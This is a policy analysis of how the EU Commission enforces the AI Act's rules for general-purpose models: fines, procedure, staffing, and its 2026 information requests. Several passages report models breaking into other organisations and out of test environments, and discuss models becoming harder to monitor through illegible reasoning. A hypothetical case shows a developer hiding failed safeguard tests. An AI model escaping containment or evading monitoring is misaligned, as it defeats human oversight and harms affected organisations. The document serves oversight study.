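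The Commission's power to order interim measures is open to challenge, because Articles 88 to 94 of the Act don't mention them. The Act authorised the Commission to settle the details of evaluations and fining proceedings, and a provider could argue that an emergency ban is a new power rather than a detail. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model where necessary, and that its regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. That answer is reasonable for a ban but weaker for other interim orders, such as an urgent change to a model's filters, because Article 93 normally allows those only after an evaluation.

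### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine. The Commission must find that a provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignored a request for information, or gave a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer
- failed to carry out a measure under Article 93
- failed to give access for an evaluation.

The ceiling is the same for all four: 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

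| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

For the smallest company in the table, the maximum is 5% of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its annual sales. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, caps fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

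Christoph mistakenly gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or access. Those figures come from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems, as Steptoe's chart of the fines shows. For the €50 billion company, the lower ceiling would be €500 million instead of €1.5 billion. The single ceiling also makes sense as policy, because if the maximum fine for concealment were a third of the maximum for the breach itself, a company might prefer to conceal a serious breach.

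It is less clear whose turnover counts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads the ceiling as 3% of the whole group's turnover, while Article 101 refers only to the provider's. Suppose a group with a turnover of €50 billion releases its models in the EU through a subsidiary with a turnover of €300 million. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion on the first reading and €15 million on the second. The Commission will almost certainly prefer the first, which is the normal approach in competition law and stops a group from reducing its fines by creating a small subsidiary.

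When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account commitments made under Article 93 and in codes of practice, so having signed the Code could reduce a fine. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but does not allow the Commission to impose one. A provider that keeps refusing access to its model therefore risks a second fine after a second procedure, rather than a penalty that grows each day.

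#### Time limits

The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if it is ongoing. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time in court.

These limits do not settle whether the Commission can fine breaches that occurred between August 2025 and August 2026, when the duties applied but Article 101 did not. If a breach continued past 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine at least the later part. If it ended before then, the provider could invoke the EU principle against retroactive penalties and would probably win.

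### The provider's rights

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider its response. The provider has at least 21 days to submit a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The implementing regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing. Three weeks is short for a dispute about hundreds of technical tests, though the Commission can allow more time.

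Once the provider has the findings, it receives the documents they cite from the file, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they may not tell the provider what they learn. This protects competitors, whose test results may be in the file, but it also means that the engineers who know the model best can't check all the evidence against the provider.

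Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The recital reproduced by Springlex presents these rights as a safeguard. Under the 2019 regulation, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

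According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act. A provider normally has two months to bring a case, and doing so doesn't suspend the decision unless the court orders it. For most decisions, the court checks whether the Commission acted lawfully and annuls the decision if it did not. For fines, it has "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can replace the Commission's figure with its own, including a higher one. A company that appeals a light fine therefore risks a larger one.

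### A case from complaint to fine

Suppose the developer from the earlier example has a worldwide turnover of €300 million. A Spanish company builds a network-security tool on the developer's model. In January 2027, the company complains that the developer won't explain the model's limits, and that anyone can get the model to write working attack code by slightly rewording a request.

The AI Office raises both points in a technical compliance dialogue. The developer sends the Spanish company the missing information, which settles the first point. On the second, it insists that its safeguards passed every test. In March, the Commission requests the full records of those tests. The developer sends them but leaves out 60 runs in which the safeguards failed.

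The office can't tell from the records how strong the safeguards are, so it consults the AI Board. In May, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access to the model with and without its filters. Two experts from the Scientific Panel get around the filters within days. They also find the 60 missing runs on the developer's servers.

In July, the office opens a structured dialogue. The developer offers only to keep improving its safeguards. If it had offered to install better filters by a fixed date and have outsiders test them, the Commission could have made that promise binding and perhaps ended the case. Instead, the Commission hears the developer's objections and then requires specific changes under Article 93. The developer completes them in September, and the model stays on the market.

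The repair doesn't cancel the earlier breaches. The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings on 4 October, alleging that the developer failed to mitigate a systemic risk and supplied incomplete information. The developer has until at least 25 October to reply. It argues that an engineer left out the 60 runs by accident. This doesn't help much, because the Commission can fine a provider for negligence.

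In February 2028, the Commission fines the developer €4 million out of a possible €15 million. It treats the missing test runs as serious but gives credit for the quick repair and the developer's commitments under the Code. The developer has two months to take the case to the General Court.

### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

Thirteen months would be fast compared with cases under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the DSA's duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of turnover,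 twice the maximum under Article 101, but only up to 1% for withholding information.

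## How the AI Office has used its powers and whether it can check providers' claims

In the first four months of enforcement, the Commission used only its mildest power over general-purpose AI models, which is to request information. It sent requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026 and later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins their models had carried out. As of 6 December 2026, it does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92, required a provider to change anything or imposed a fine.

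### The year of voluntary dialogue

The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 in informal talks with providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". By the end of that year, the office expected companies to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

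The talks did not secure compliance even with the duty that is easiest to check. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, so anyone can see whether they have done it. A year after the duty began, many developers had published only sketchy information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cooperation alone is therefore a weak guarantee that companies will meet duties that outsiders can't observe.

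### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

News reports disagree about which companies received which questions, and when. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report, says more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security, with questions about transparency and copyright following later. Euractiv reports that the 30 companies received questions about copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, in the same week.

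Euractiv's version is more likely. It fits Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Epoch AI could identify only 12 developers above the compute threshold in mid-2025, so it is doubtful that more than 30 companies had duties under that article a year later.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

| Subject | What the Commission wanted to know |
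|---|---|
| Security | How companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model |
| External evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside |
| Monitoring | How companies keep track of what people do with a model after its release |

The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

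The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but unlike simple requests in other areas of EU law, they required an answer. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before a company risked a fine for not answering. The office may well intend to proceed that way, but Article 101 also allows a fine for ignoring the first request.

#### Companies that may have been left out

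Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the safety request to every provider, because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also indicated that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier described the Commission as in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two may not have received a formal request in August.

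Article 101 allows fines for misleading answers to a formal request, but not for misleading statements in an informal conversation. If the office sent no formal requests to the companies it knew best, smaller developers had to answer under threat of a fine while the companies with the most capable models did not.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin. Virkkunen then named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in an interview with the German news agency dpa, and mentioned several Chinese companies without naming them. The Commission had not identified any recipient before then, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Risto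 Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), said the trade news service MLex had reported that Meta also received questions.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that members of the Scientific Panel had contributed questions since a special meeting on 9 October. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a November news report summarised by Uuk.

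Bloomberg dates the requests to October, while the report that Uuk summarises presents them as news in November. There were probably two rounds, because Virkkunen had named both companies as recipients by 12 October, which left the panel almost no time to draft questions after its meeting on 9 October.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's powers start |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
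| 11 September | Regnier warns that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| By 12 October | Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests |
| By 24 November | News reports describe further questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

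The investigations could open in December or January, according to the Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument depends on whether the Act covers testing before release, which is disputed. The Commission would have a stronger case if it concerned models already on the market. A company that learns in July that its model can break out of a test environment has new evidence about the risks of any similar model it sells, and Article 55 requires it to assess those risks. The companies' answers to the question about what they have changed since the incidents could show whether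 they made that assessment.

### What rests on a provider's word

A provider calculates its own training compute, runs most of its own tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also chooses its outside evaluators and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. The AI Office can ask for documents on all of this, but it needs other evidence to check whether what they say is true.

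| What the provider states | What the AI Office would need to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Records of chips, running time and training data | Some of the compute doesn't count |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Records of all runs, and access to the model with the fewest safeguards | Repeating tests takes many people |
| Strength of safeguards | Its own attempts to get around them | Few people are skilled enough |
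| Security of model weights | Server logs, outside reviews and visits to data centres | Chapter V gives no power to inspect premises |
| Number and causes of incidents | Internal logs and accounts from staff | The office may not know that anything happened |

The AI Office may not be able to check a developer's claim about training compute from data-centre bills alone. Suppose a developer states that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk. On 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, that would take about 21 days. The office obtains the bills, which show that the chips ran for 30 days, enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer replies that it spent the other nine days on failed experiments, whose compute doesn't count towards the total. The bills wouldn't show whether that is true. To check, the office would need the logs of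 each training run and staff who can interpret them.

Test results are harder to check because they vary by chance. In the earlier cyberattack example, a company's model solved 14 of 40 hacking challenges. If the AI Office tried the model on 40 other challenges of the same difficulty and it solved 20, that would be only weak evidence that the company had understated the model's ability. A gap of at least six would arise by chance about one time in five even if both tests were sound. To detect a true difference of this size (35% against 50%) four times out of five, each test would need about 170 challenges. Each challenge is meant to take a human expert a working week, so building such a test would be a large project.

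Claims about safeguards are the easiest of these to check. A tester who gets a model to help with an attack has shown that the safeguard can fail, and may not need special access if the model is sold to the public. Claims about security are the hardest to check, because the AI Office can't enter a data centre to see who has access.

If models become harder to monitor, all these checks will become less reliable. Evaluators often read a model's chain of thought to find out whether it has noticed it is being tested or is planning something it shouldn't. If a model stops writing its reasoning in a form people can follow, the provider's staff lose this evidence, and the AI Office can't get it by requesting more documents.

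The office can still catch some false statements with little effort by comparing what a provider tells it with the provider's framework, Model Reports and public statements, and with reports from whistleblowers and victims. For instance, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own models. This method works best for events that leave traces outside the company.

### Who would do the checking

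In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A few weeks later, Stan (2026) put the unit's staff at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The difference may come from how vacancies or temporary staff were counted, but either way the unit has about 40 people at most.

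Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Christoph reports that it recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but does not give the calculation behind the figure. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so a separate estimate would be useful.

Suppose 15 providers have models with systemic risk, the most the chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected, and each sends the AI Office four Model Reports or updates a year. Suppose also that two people spend three weeks checking each one, and that the office tests one model from each provider every year, with three testers spending four weeks on each of the four compulsory risks.

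| Task | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|
| Checking reports: 15 × 4 × 2 × 3 | 360 |
| Testing models: 15 × 4 × 3 × 4 | 720 |
| Total | 1,080 |

With 44 working weeks in a year, this would take about 25 people. A unit of 40 could manage it, but would have only about 15 people left for incident reports, requests for information, frameworks and the review of the Code. With 45 providers, the same two tasks would need about 74 people. Pour Demain's figure is higher than this, but it covers all supervision of general-purpose models. Four weeks of testing may be too little for the most capable models. The safety unit therefore seems large enough for today's small group of leading developers, but too small if the group grows quickly. The AI Omnibus has also given the AI Office more AI systems to supervise.

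#### Help from outside

The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation of models, according to Mätzler. It can also draw on the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed on 1 June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most of them work in academia and serve in a personal capacity, so they add expertise but are not full-time investigators. At their meeting on 23 November, they were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations and the main risks.

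In 2025, the AI Office also invited contractors to bid for about €9 million of technical assistance work over three years, mostly on particular systemic risks. In July 2026, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* announced another call to strengthen the EU's capacity for evaluating models, especially in cybersecurity. The aim is for this capacity to be working by 2027, so the AI Office gained the legal power to evaluate models before the EU had all the people and tools it wanted. Contracts can't quickly enlarge the pool of qualified evaluators, which Christoph describes as even thinner than the office's own staff.

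ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both in September, according to Cornelißen. These tests don't appear to be formal evaluations under Article 92. They could give the AI Office independent evidence about the models' hacking abilities, but they are less likely to help it assess biological risks or manipulation, which are outside ENISA's field.

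### The dispute over enforcement

#### Whether the Commission has been too slow

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission for weaker enforcement than he would like and thinks companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models, according to Uuk's interview with Jahangir.

Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made more specific demands in an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper also signed, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations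 about matters such as compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. The European Council's members have a large say in the EU's budget, and therefore in how many people the AI Office can hire, although the European Council doesn't enforce the AI Act itself.

The Commission opened its case against X about four months after the Digital Services Act's duties took effect, so its record under that law does not support the general criticism that it is slow. Opening cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would be about as fast.

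The critics have a better case on the incidents. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in before the Commission's powers began in August, yet the formal questions about it seem to have come only in October. Logs can be lost in two months, and people can forget details.

The letter's strongest part is its demand for verification. The outside evaluators that the Code requires are only a partial check on a provider's own tests, because the provider chooses and often pays them.

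Some members of the Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, believe that faster enforcement would not by itself compensate victims. A fine under the AI Act goes to the EU, not to the company whose servers an AI agent has broken into. The Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to claim compensation, and Benifei wants a new one.

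#### Costs to competitiveness

In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the main parts of the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would make it harder for Europe to compete in developing and using AI. The AI Omnibus later gave them much of what they wanted, but only for high-risk systems.

There is little evidence so far that enforcement of Chapter V has harmed European companies. The Commission has not kept any model off the market, and answering its requests mainly takes lawyers' and engineers' time. Most of the developers with the heaviest duties are American or Chinese. European companies could still suffer indirectly if a foreign developer released its best models later in the EU, or not at all, to avoid the rules. A recall would also harm everyone who had built products on the model.

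Some technology companies object that the rules are already out of date. Virkkunen replied, in the interview Dunya News carried, that the legislators had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. She is right that Article 55 is general enough to cover risks nobody foresaw in 2024, but the fixed compute threshold has not kept up as well.

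#### Objections from the US government

The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The Trump administration has since opposed European digital rules that it considers unfair to American companies. The EU has failed to persuade President Trump to support a global agreement on AI, according to a November 2026 Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. EU officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make an agreement more likely.

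The Commission has questioned two American companies the most, but both had admitted that their models broke into other organisations. Chinese companies also received requests. Outsiders can't fully test the charge of bias against American companies because the Commission has not published a list of recipients. Mistral, the leading EU developer, did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. Publishing the list would show whether Mistral had to answer the same questions as its American competitors.

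#### Dialogue first

The Commission's preference for informal dialogue over formal powers has advantages. A small office can get answers from engineers in days, and a company that trusts the officials may tell them about a problem before it has to. If a company expects anything it says to be used as evidence, it will have its lawyers answer instead of its engineers.

The public evidence from the first year is mostly unfavourable to dialogue. Many developers did not publish their training summaries until the Commission demanded an explanation, if they have done so at all, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were not enough. Dialogue may have achieved more in private, for example by persuading a company to add a safeguard, but neither the Commission nor the companies have published examples.

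The AI Office could keep most of the benefit by talking to a company first and then sending a short formal request for the same information. The Commission could then fine the company for a false or misleading answer.
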